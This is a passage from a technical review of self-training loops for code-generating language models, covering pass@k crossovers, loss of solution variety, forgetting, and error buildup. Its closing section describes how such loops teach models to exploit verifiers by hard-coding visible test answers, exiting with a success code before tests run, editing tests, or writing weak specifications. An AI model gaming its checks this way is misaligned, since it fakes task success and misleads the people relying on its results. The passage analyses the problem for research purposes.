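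A made-up example shows how a crossover can happen. Suppose the round-zero model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on one to 30% and lowers it on the other to 1%. The table shows the average chance of solving a problem.

| Samples | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15.5% |
| 8 | 34% | 51% |
| 64 | 96% | 74% |

With one sample, the large gain on one problem outweighs the small loss on the other. With 64 samples, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, so the gain hardly matters. The trained model still misses the second problem more than half the time. At large k, the score depends almost entirely on the problems with the lowest success rates. With a thousand samples, the trained model in this example would almost certainly solve both problems too, so a crossover doesn't show that a solution has disappeared.

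Self-training can lower some success rates. Probabilities have to add up to one, so making the usual working approaches more probable makes others less probable, including some that a few problems need. In Strozzi's table, going from 8 to 64 samples on the easy set raises the round-zero model's success rate by 22 points but the trained model's by only 8.5. The trained model gained less even though the training data became more varied: the average number of distinct correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

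Strozzi also examines why a skill can seem to appear from nothing. Some types of task scored zero before training and above zero afterwards, but the test set had only a handful of tasks of each type. A model that can solve 20% of the tasks of some type will fail all four in a sample of four 41% of the time. When Strozzi measured such types on more tasks, the round-zero model solved between 5% and 38% of them. That model could also solve many tasks that needed four-part programs, although its training had stopped at three parts.

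The same caution applies to Strozzi's own conclusions. On about 11% of tasks, the round-zero model found programs that fitted the two visible examples but none that handled the rest, and Strozzi treats these tasks as a limit that self-training can't pass. However, 64 failures on a task show only that the success rate is probably below about 5%, not that the model can't solve it at all. The crossover is still good evidence that this model's coverage narrowed at a budget of 64 samples.

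### Training on the answers to failures

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, uses a different loop, in which the model learns from the correct answers to questions it got wrong. Qwen3-4B has to predict what a short Lua program prints, without writing out any reasoning.

1. The current model writes programs about topics in the Lua manual and predicts each program's output four times.
2. If at least one prediction is wrong, the program joins a pool, with the output from a real Lua interpreter as the answer.
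3. The original model trains on the whole pool and becomes the current model.

The pool held 300 programs after the first round, 900 after the second and 2,100 after the third. It could include programs whose output the model never predicted correctly, so the training data wasn't limited to what the model could already do, unlike in the ordinary loop.

Schröder ran this procedure four times. On a newly written exam of 2,340 questions, the average score started at 8.3% and was 8.7% after one round, 13.8% after two and 16.7% after three. The first round had no measurable effect, and the third added less than the second.

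To test whether the rounds themselves helped, Schröder had the original model write and select all 2,100 programs, then trained it on them in a single run. This matched-data control scored 14.6%, achieving about three quarters of the gain without any later model. The remaining 2.1 points may be due to the rounds, but the result is inconclusive because the interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points. The three rounds also used 57% more training steps than the single run, and they required extra work to write and test programs with each new model.

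When Schröder let the original model write out its reasoning, it scored at least 47.3% on the same exam, far above the trained model's score. Training improved quick prediction, but nothing in the results suggests that it enabled the model to do anything the original couldn't already do by reasoning.

Learning from answers seems to have been important on this task. In earlier experiments, Schröder rewarded the model for its own correct attempts instead, and the model's exam score barely changed. The approach also has limits. Two generations of a 27-billion-parameter agent trained on its own experience did no better than the original, although the original already passed that exam nine times in ten.

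### Why the results differ

| | Zhou and colleagues | Strozzi | Schröder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a game project | Write a text-transformation program | Predict a program's output |
| Training data | Accepted projects, plus the original 111 | Newest accepted programs | Correct answers to the model's failures |
| Rounds | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain per round (points) | 4.8, 17.3, 11.3 | 7.2, 1.9 (pass@8, easy set) | 0.4, 5.0, 2.9 |
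| Test of reach | 512 samples on four briefs | 64 samples on every task | None |

Much of the disagreement is about what "compounds" means. Zhou and colleagues say self-training compounds because each round adds to the one before. Strozzi says it doesn't, because the gains slow down and the trained model never exceeds the round-zero model's pass@64. Both descriptions can be true of the same loop. Zhou and colleagues' follow-up with 512 samples per brief would count as amplification under Strozzi's definition.

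Zhou and colleagues' swap and Schröder's matched-data control are similar tests of whether data from a later model helps when the amount of data is held constant. The swap showed a gain of 8.8 points, and the control showed an uncertain gain of 2.1 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the later model in the swap wrote the projects used as training targets. In Schröder's loop, the interpreter always supplies the targets, so a better model can only improve the choice of questions.

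A better model also changes how much data a round yields. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of accepted game projects rose from 4.6% to 9.8% and then 17.5% over the rounds, so the same number of samples yielded more data each round. Schröder's loop instead collects failures, which became scarcer. At least one prediction was wrong for 84% to 93% of the programs proposed in the first round, compared with 47% to 54% in the third.

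Strozzi's gains slowed partly because the model had less room to improve. It already solved 46% of the easy tasks with eight samples, while Zhou and colleagues started from a success rate of 8.8%. But this probably doesn't explain all of the slowdown, because the gains also shrank as a share of the tasks that remained unsolved, from about 13% in the first round to 4% in the second. Strozzi's choice to drop old data each round may have contributed, since Zhou and colleagues' training set kept growing.

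A test also can't show that training expanded a model's reach if the starting model could already solve every problem. In the game experiment, the starting model eventually solved every test brief, so no later model could have solved more. Coding benchmarks often have this problem. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model's pass@64 on coding was almost at its maximum before reinforcement learning began. Finding no expansion on such a test is weak evidence that none occurred.

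The number of rounds also matters, because early gains can soon stop. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite correct Lean proofs so that they were shorter, more modular or less dependent on named lemmas. They built pairs of better and worse proofs from the model's own attempts, trained it to prefer the better ones, and mixed in data from earlier rounds. This method is related to the basic loop but differs from it by using failures as well as successes. The table shows the average improvement per proof, using the best of 16 attempts. Length is measured in proof steps removed, modularity in independent subproofs added, and dependencies in named lemmas removed.

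| Measure | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | not run |

For length and modularity, the second round added more than the first, the third added very little, and the fourth made the model worse. Anyone who had stopped after two rounds could have reported accelerating gains.

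Ahuja and colleagues attribute the plateau to saturation, meaning that the model had learned the most common and useful rewrites. That may be right for length, where the share of proofs that Lean accepted hardly changed between the third and fourth rounds. For dependencies, the share fell from 46% in the second round to 37% in the third, so the decline may have come from riskier edits that broke more proofs. A model trained with ReST-EM also got worse on APPS in its second round.

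### The same dispute in online reinforcement learning

The debate over whether training lets a model solve new problems began mostly with online reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one or a few samples per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 samples.

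They found the same pattern in code, where tests make lucky guesses unlikely. They tested one of their coding models, trained on 12,000 competitive-programming problems, on LiveCodeBench and on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests. In a separate mathematics experiment, a model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce, partly because the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They also show that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but this analysis covers only two problems with 16 answers each. However, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than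 its base model at every number of attempts tested. This fits the idea that new abilities have to come from outside the model, such as from a stronger teacher.

The best-known counterexample is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025), which trained a model on varied tasks for thousands of steps, far longer than earlier work. According to Strozzi, ProRL raised pass@k at every k and solved some problems that the base model never solved at any tested budget. Long runs often stall, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains how ProRL avoids this. A common method penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and this penalty grows until it outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, which resets the penalty to zero.

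A plateau can come from the training settings rather than a lack of things left to learn. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which continuing without changes made scores on Codeforces programming problems drop sharply. Training became stable again after a reset of the reference copy of the model and the optimiser, the part of the training software that tracks recent updates.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that many reported crossovers rest on weak evidence. Pass@k values for neighbouring k come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't show that two curves cross. Yang instead requires statistical support for both an early lead and a later deficit, accounting for all values of k at once. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and only before correcting for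 the number of comparisons. The curves visibly crossed for all four of the models that Yue and colleagues had also used, but only one of those crossings had adequate support, by a narrow margin.

The token limit can determine the result, because a checker marks an unfinished answer as wrong. For the mathematics model DeepScaleR-1.5B, Yang found no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000, and a well-supported one at 32,000. At 8,000, the limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's, so the base model looked weaker than it was. On Python problems, DeepScaleR and the released ProRL model had higher pass@1 than the base model at 8,000 tokens, with no supported crossover. At 2,000 tokens, both scored below the base model at every k up to 64.

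Yang then compared models on 1,060 competition problems at 32,000 tokens. The ProRL model beat its base by 11.4 points with one sample but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128. DeepScaleR also had a well-supported crossover from leading its base to trailing it, but neither of two 7-billion-parameter models did. These results count against the view that prolonged training always keeps a model ahead of its base when many samples are drawn, though they don't refute ProRL's results on other kinds of task.

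The ProRL model's deficit came from a small number of hard problems on which it had settled on a wrong answer. With 128 attempts, it solved 11 problems that the base model missed, but missed 33 that the base model solved. Training raised the average success rate on hard problems, but two problems with the same starting rate could end up with very different ones. The base model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, and the trained model solved one 105 times and the other not once.

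Yang also trained models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples on the hardest. Four versions trained with the online method GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind, solving 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096 samples. Each of these final deficits is too small to be certain on its own. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 samples, a gap large enough to rule out chance. But the model didn't write those solutions, so this result is about learning from outside answers, as in Schröder's loop, and can't settle how ordinary self-training behaves with so many samples.

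Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a theory of why training hurts some problems. It treats a model as a mixture of strategies used across many problems. If w_j is the chance of picking strategy j, and q_xj is the chance that this strategy solves problem x, then the success rate on x is

p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

Training changes the strategies' weights w, which always add up to one. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, every gain in pass@1 makes the model worse at some problems, because raising one strategy's weight lowers another's. If only worse-than-average strategies can solve the hardest problems, the losses fall on those problems and a crossover follows. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, shifting weight to it makes the model no worse at any of them.

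Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't expand the set of problems a model can solve, but the setup largely assumes this. The values of q never change, so the model can't learn a new strategy or get better at carrying out an old one. The theory explains how redistributing probability can produce a crossover, but it doesn't establish how far real training goes beyond redistribution.

Training a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before is hard because learning needs some success to start from. On a path-finding task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods learned nothing when the base model never succeeded. All four mastered an easier version that the base model solved about 20% of the time. In DELTA, partial credit took a model from no successes in 12,800 attempts to near-complete mastery. This is the strongest evidence that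 training can sometimes work even when the model has no successes at the start.

### What a convincing test needs

Showing that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before self-training requires enough samples from the round-zero model. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate is probably below about 3/n. That limit is about 9% after 32 failures, 0.6% after 512 and 0.07% after 4,096. The number of samples needed depends on how low a success rate the claim has to rule out. With 256 samples, a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries and one it solves once in a hundred thousand will usually both show no successes. With 4,096 samples, the model would solve the first at least once 98% of the time and the second 4% of the time. For comparing two models, adding problems often helps more than adding samples. In one of Yang's simulations, a comparison using about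 a million samples, split equally between the two models, detected a real deficit 88% of the time when the samples were spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time with 1,000.

An experiment has to compare repeated rounds with one large batch from the round-zero model to show that the rounds help. Matching the number of training examples tests whether later models write better data. A comparison that matches the number of samples instead also counts the additional working programs that later models find, which are part of the benefit of rounds in the ordinary loop. Both comparisons should keep training compute equal. Singh and colleagues ran something close to the second comparison in mathematics, where a single ReST-EM round with three times the samples came within 1.6 points of three rounds.

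A fresh exam matters because reusing a test, or choosing its questions from those the model has failed, can make the model seem to improve when it hasn't. Schröder's original exam contained 889 questions that the model had failed during selection. When tested again, the model answered 12 of them correctly, and after one round of training, each of the four trained versions answered between 92 and 131. On the fresh exam, the first round added only 0.4 points. A model that fails a question once may get it right next time by luck, so scores on a set of past failures tend to rise even without learning.

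Repeating the whole training procedure is just as important, because test scores alone can't show how much a result depends on luck in training. In Strozzi's first run, the gain on the hard set grew from 3.2 to 3.9 points, which could have been mistaken for acceleration, but improvement slowed in all four runs of the later comparison. Schröder also retrained a model on the same data, changing only the seed. The two versions disagreed on 144 exam questions, and one was right on 87 of them. Under a standard significance test, that difference would count as a real improvement (p = 0.008).

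## What does the model lose over the rounds?

Over repeated rounds, a model can lose some of its ways of solving a problem and some of its skills outside the training task, and it can pick up errors from its own earlier programs. Pass@1 can keep rising while all of this happens. These problems have different causes, so fixing one can make another worse.

### Lost variety

A pass/fail verifier gives every working program the same credit, so nothing in the basic loop stops common solutions from crowding out rare ones. The odd-numbers problem has at least two natural solutions. One tracks positions with `enumerate`, as in the earlier example, and the other takes every second element with the slice `lst[::2]`. Suppose 80% of the model's working programs use `enumerate` and 20% use the slice, each round keeps five working programs, and the retrained model exactly reproduces the proportions among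 those five.

The chance that none of the five programs uses the slice is 0.8^5, or 33%. By the end of a second round, the slice has disappeared 48% of the time and `enumerate` less than 1% of the time. In this idealised model, a solution that has disappeared never comes back. The slice's average share over many such runs stays at 20%, so the loop isn't biased against it, but chance alone removes rare solutions far more often than common ones. Keeping fifty programs would make the slice quite safe, but a batch of that size would still miss a solution that makes up only 1% of the working programs about 60% of the time.

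Sampling at a low temperature also favours common choices. If a single token decides between the two solutions, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the slice's share from 20% to 12% after one round and 6% after two.

Khan, BG and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of narrowing in a real loop, described in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*. In their method, VisReP, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama writes short Python programs that answer questions about pictures by calling vision tools, such as an object detector. The loop accepts a program if its answer matches the one in the dataset. Khan and colleagues reduced each program to its syntax tree, which records the code's structure, and ignored details such as variable names. The number of distinct trees fell by almost half over the rounds.

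The model was still finding new forms. About 700 trees carried over from each round to the next, but the set moved steadily away from what the original model had written. Accuracy on the question-answering benchmark rose from 50.0% to 59.2%. The tree count includes failed samples, so part of its drop may only reflect fewer kinds of mistake.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran several rounds of self-training with Mistral-7B and sampled 50 answers per problem after each round. They measured correct and incorrect answers separately, and both became less varied in wording and meaning, as well as in the equations used in mathematical answers.

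Online reinforcement learning can narrow a model's solutions even more sharply. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark whose checker reports which solution the model found as well as whether it is correct. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, they measure variety as

1 − Σ_c q_c²

which is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. In the example above, it starts at 0.32 and falls to about 0.11 after two rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't rise just because the model is right more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After online training, the number was as low as 22.

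More sampling doesn't necessarily bring the missing solutions back. D'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions on average, the model produced between one and four distinct solutions.

### Ways to keep variety, and their costs

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates. Keeping one program of each kind would change the ratio in the example from 4:1 to 1:1, but only if at least one sample used the slice, because removing duplicates can't restore a solution that the model didn't sample.

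Removing duplicates can also give wrong programs more weight. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 correct programs of three kinds and ten wrong ones that all differ. Removing duplicates leaves three correct programs and ten wrong ones, so precision falls from 90% to 23%. Removing duplicates is therefore safest with a strict verifier.

d'Aliberti and colleagues use a related method during online training. They store the first verified example of each solution and keep training on all the stored examples equally, so a solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a hundred times. This raised both accuracy and variety across three sizes of model. It requires an extra training update on up to 16 stored examples each time a problem comes up. It also needs a way to decide when two solutions differ, which ordinary unit tests don't provide. Other remedies for online training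 change the objective instead. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two such approaches: penalising the model for becoming too predictable, and training directly for pass@k.

A team can also prompt the model for variety before sampling solutions. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct list several approaches to a competitive-programming problem, then write a solution with each. They trained the model on these solutions as though it had produced the approach unprompted. The table shows average results on problems from LiveCodeBench and OJBench that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

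| Training data | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 independent samples per problem | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 64 independent samples per problem | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed approaches per problem | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect solutions from 4 listed approaches per problem | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Testing on problems that the original model failed makes any retrained model look better than it is, but the models trained on independent samples had the same advantage and barely improved. The method requires only one extra model call per problem.

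The last row is surprising, since the model learned nothing from failing programs in Zhou and colleagues' APPS experiments. The difference may be because Gurung and colleagues trained on the reasoning as well as the program, and reasoning about a sensible approach can be useful even when the final code fails. The model also used a planning step that the independent samples lacked, so variety may not explain the whole gain. The experiment covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether the variety would last.

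Averaging weights is a remedy that doesn't require changing the training data. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on mathematics for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. They averaged each parameter in the latest model with the same parameter in a copy saved after the first epoch. The averaged model almost completely recovered the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the latest model.

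One explanation for the drop in pass@k is that success rates spread out across problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@2 of 75%. A model that always solves one and never solves the other also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@2 is only 50%. Long fine-tuning pushes success rates towards these extremes. Averaging the weights reduced the spread and raised the average success rate. Sampling at a higher temperature reduced the spread but lowered the average, and stopping training at the best pass@k also lowered pass@1.

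The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data. Averaging requires little more than storing an old copy of the model. The experiments used one long training run on ready-made solutions to mathematics problems. The obvious equivalent in the self-training loop is to average the latest model with one from an earlier round, but it remains unclear how well that works for code.

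Dang and colleagues also prove a result that supports acting early. In a simplified setting with several equally good actions and one bad one, standard online methods end up choosing only one of the good actions. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this, but the good actions then keep their original proportions, so training never makes the model more varied than it was at the start.

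### Forgotten skills

Training on one task changes parameters that the model also uses for others, so skills that the loop never tests can get worse. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for several rounds on grade-school word problems, then tested it on algebra from a harder collection. In the versions fine-tuned on correct answers, algebra accuracy fell significantly over the rounds. A version trained only with preference optimisation became more accurate overall, but the gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened, so the gain came mostly from easy ones.

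They call this pattern self-improvement reversal. On the training tasks, pass@1 generally rose for four or five rounds before it levelled off or fell slightly, so the run would have looked successful from those scores alone. The gains on code were small. Fine-tuning on correct programs raised Mistral-7B's best MBPP score from 35.2% to 35.8%.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared one round of self-training with online reinforcement learning. For self-training, they sampled answers from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety questions.

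For a similar gain on the trained task, self-training lowered the other scores significantly, while the online method GRPO caused no noticeable drop. Reducing the learning rate tenfold lessened the forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the trained task, even with more epochs.

Stale data seems to cause much of the forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new training data at the start of each epoch, it forgot substantially less. This is a good argument for many short rounds over one long one, although none of their tasks involved code.

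In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on the coding benchmark HumanEval and five other benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. Online reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged as the model improved at its new task, while supervised fine-tuning on solutions from outside the model lowered them substantially.

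"RL's Razor" found that forgetting depends mostly on how far the trained model moves from the original on the new task, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. The training algorithm mattered much less than the data. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning itself. An online method that ignored failures also preserved old skills well, so preserving them doesn't depend on learning from failures.

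In the ideal case, a self-trained model should therefore forget little, because the perfectly filtered model is the closest to the original, by one version of this distance, of all models that always pass. But real fine-tuning goes over a limited batch of answers several times, which pulls the model towards those particular answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning keeps only the strategies that appear in its training examples, while online training strengthens every strategy that works.

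Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do worse than online training. In the same work, one fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored higher than the online versions on a graduate-level science test outside its training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model learned a science task faster with fine-tuning than with online training, but that fine-tuning disrupted more of the internal circuits the model used for its earlier skills.

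A model can even forget how to solve problems that are still in its training set. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* isolates this effect by fine-tuning the original model in one pass on the successful answers from an online run. One version trained on the answers in the order the run produced them, and the other trained on them in random order. "Unrecovered loss" is the gap between a model's best success rate on each problem and its final rate, averaged over problems. The table shows the results for Python, with pass@k in percentages and the loss in points.

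| Model | Order | pass@1 | pass@64 | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 66.1 | 84.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Random | 64.8 | 85.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Original | 53.2 | 71.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Random | 57.0 | 77.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Original | 61.7 | 77.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Random | 62.8 | 79.3 | 2.8 |

Random order reduced the loss for every model, although Qwen2.5-3B reached a higher pass@1 with the original order. A self-training loop resembles the original order if it continues from the latest model and trains only on that model's newest programs, since each round can overwrite what the model learned in the previous one. It resembles random order if it restarts and trains on a shuffled pool of programs from all rounds.

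Adding old successes back in also helped the online run. It raised pass@64 on Python by 3.5 to 13.3 points, while pass@1 changed by −0.9 to +2.2 points. The method requires storing old answers and training on them again.

Restarting from the original model also limits forgetting, as Singh and colleagues' HumanEval scores suggested. It fits Chen and colleagues' advice to use fresh data, because the original model can train on programs written by the latest one. However, it requires repeated training and can't restore variety that the accepted programs have already lost.

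Stopping early is the other common remedy, and *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) shows why it is tempting. Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming using REINFORCE, a basic online method. In one long run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the task hadn't changed. Penalties for moving away from the earlier model didn't prevent the collapse.

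Lin then divided training into ten runs of 20 steps, each starting where the last had finished. The final pass@1 averaged 11.8%. This average rose to 22.2% when each run started from the previous run's best checkpoint and stopped soon after the step at which that checkpoint had appeared. GRPO without early stopping did nearly as well, at 20.7%. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave 17.0%, because one of the three repetitions collapsed in its last run.

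Early stopping thus helps only if someone tests the model often enough to find the peak, which takes computing time and relies on noisy scores. It also can only guard against losses that the test measures. A checkpoint with the best pass@1 may already have lost variety or skills in other areas.

### Inherited errors

If the verifier accepts a wrong program, the loop trains the next model to write more programs like it. This solution to the odd-numbers problem contains a bug:

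```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst
               if lst.index(x) % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

The call `lst.index(x)` returns the first position at which x occurs, so the program goes wrong when a number appears twice. For [3, 3], it returns 6 instead of 3. If no test contains a repeated number, the program passes.

Suppose the model writes a correct program 10% of the time, a buggy program that passes the tests 5% of the time, and programs that fail the tests 85% of the time. After one round with unlimited samples and a perfect fit to the programs that passed, it writes a correct program 67% of the time and the buggy one 33% of the time. Its measured pass rate rises from 15% to 100%, so the tests no longer filter anything out and further rounds leave the bug in place.

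On this problem, the model has become much better despite the bug. The greater danger is that it now uses `lst.index` more often on other problems that involve positions. If their tests also lack repeated numbers, more buggy programs enter the accepted set. On a problem that the model can't yet solve correctly, the buggy version may be the only program available to train on.

A program can answer a question about a picture correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a program that looks for an empty basket but never checks whether it is plastic still gives the right answer if the only basket is plastic. Khan and colleagues found that VisReP improved accuracy at first, but these gains reversed in later rounds as the model learned such reasoning.

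Khan and colleagues stabilised the loop with a little human work. They identified which of the dataset's about 100 question types were falling in training accuracy, and wrote one corrected program for each of those types. During self-training, the prompt for any question of those types included the corrected program as an example. With this change, the model improved on nearly all question types over ten rounds.

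Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, studied how errors build up without a verifier. They first trained small transformers on correct answers to short arithmetic problems. In each round, the model answered slightly longer problems and then trained on its own answers, along with all the earlier data. When the digits were in reverse order, which makes addition easier for a transformer, a model that started with 16-digit numbers learned to add 100-digit numbers almost without error.

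When digits were in the normal order, the model's accuracy collapsed within a few rounds. Training on wrong answers to problems of one length made the model worse at the next length, so it produced more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded any that were much shorter than the longest answer in the same batch. With this filter, the model stayed above 98% accuracy for numbers of up to 70 digits.

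Multiplication needed a stronger filter, so Lee and colleagues trained five models instead of one and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93.3%.

The model tolerated a surprising number of deliberately added errors in its training data before its accuracy crashed, and it tolerated more after 20 rounds than after five. Realistic errors, such as a missing digit or a digit off by one, did more harm than random answers. The model also got worse over time at the specific problems for which it had trained on a wrong answer. It memorised those mistakes, but still learned the general method as long as wrong answers didn't dominate.

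These results only partly carry over to code. Running a program removes most errors however confident the model is, so an avalanche should be much less likely than in arithmetic without checks. But the errors that get past a test suite tend to be systematic, like the `lst.index` bug, and Lee and colleagues found structured errors to be the more harmful kind. The choice of check also mattered in their maze experiments, where checking every move along a path kept the training data much cleaner than checking only that the path ended in the right place.

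### Replacing old data or adding to it

Research on model collapse also shows how errors can build up over generations of training on generated data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares ways of using such data in linear regression, where each model learns from the previous model's labels with random noise added. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, every refit adds roughly the same squared error, so the total grows linearly with the number of generations.

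If the data accumulates instead, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, so its noise adds only about 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however long the process runs. Throwing away old data and generating a larger batch each time gives less protection. If batch i is i times as large as the first, it adds about 1/i as much error, and that sum keeps growing, though slowly. After ten generations, the total error is about 10 times that of the first fit if each batch replaces the last and stays the same size, 2.9 times if the replacement batches grow, and 1.5 times if the data accumulates.

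These results assume that nobody checks the generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, but an accurate verifier can reduce this risk by adding information from outside the model. Singh and colleagues and the CWM team replaced their data every round, and their models didn't collapse over the few rounds they ran, although the second round on APPS lowered test scores.

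The theory applies more directly to whatever the verifier doesn't check. Tests usually don't check a program's comments, its readability, its behaviour on untested inputs, or how varied the accepted programs are. Nothing corrects a drift in these qualities, so they change from round to round much as they would with unfiltered data. A loop could therefore keep its pass rate while its code became steadily harder to read.

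As programs accumulate, training takes longer, and early false positives stay in the training set unless someone removes them. Removing them is easier for code than for most generated text, because a team that improves its tests can rerun every stored program and discard those that now fail.

Mixing in human-written programs gives the model some training data that stays the same from round to round. Lee and colleagues kept their original correct answers in the training data throughout. But according to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), one well-known proof that mixing real and generated data is stable requires a starting model that is already close to the real data and a large enough share of real data.

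Human solutions can also do harm if they differ too much from what the model would write. Singh and colleagues found that training on them worked less well than training on the model's own programs, and Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that moving further from the original model causes more forgetting. Khan and colleagues avoided most of this harm by using human programs only as examples in the prompt, and only for questions where the loop was going wrong. To do the same for ordinary code, a team would first need a way to find which accepted programs are wrong without relying on the loop's own tests.

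## How does the loop teach a model to exploit its verifier?

The loop trains on every program that passes the check. When some programs pass without doing the task, each round makes the model more likely to write programs like them. The simplest shortcut is to fit the visible tests, for example by hard-coding their expected answers. A program can also exit with a success code before any test has run, and an agent with write access to a repository may be able to change the tests. In formal verification, a model that writes its own specifications can write one so weak that almost any program meets it.

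All of these are false positives, like the `lst.index` bug, but they spread more easily. That bug affects only problems that involve positions in a list, whereas looking up stored answers works on any problem whose tests the model can see, and takes no more skill on a hard problem than on an easy one.

### From 1% to 50% in one round

Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly 1% of the time and passes the verifier with a shortcut another 1% of the time. One ideal round, with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, makes every passing program 50 times as likely, so both rates rise to 50%. The model has improved, but its measured pass rate has risen from 2% to 100% even though half of its programs are still shortcuts. As with the `lst.index` bug, further rounds on this problem leave the split unchanged.

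The result depends heavily on how hard the problem is. If the shortcut rate stays at 1%, the shares are as follows.

| Honest success rate | Shortcuts among accepted programs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Shortcuts therefore become common on the hardest problems first. If the model can't solve a problem at all, every accepted program is a shortcut. A wrong test has the same effect, because only programs that reproduce the wrong answer can pass it.

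Luck matters when samples are few. With a hundred samples at these 1% rates, there is a 23% chance that all the accepted programs are shortcuts and an equal chance that all are genuine solutions. The rule for choosing among passing programs also matters, and selecting for speed may favour shortcuts because looking up an answer usually takes less time than computing it.

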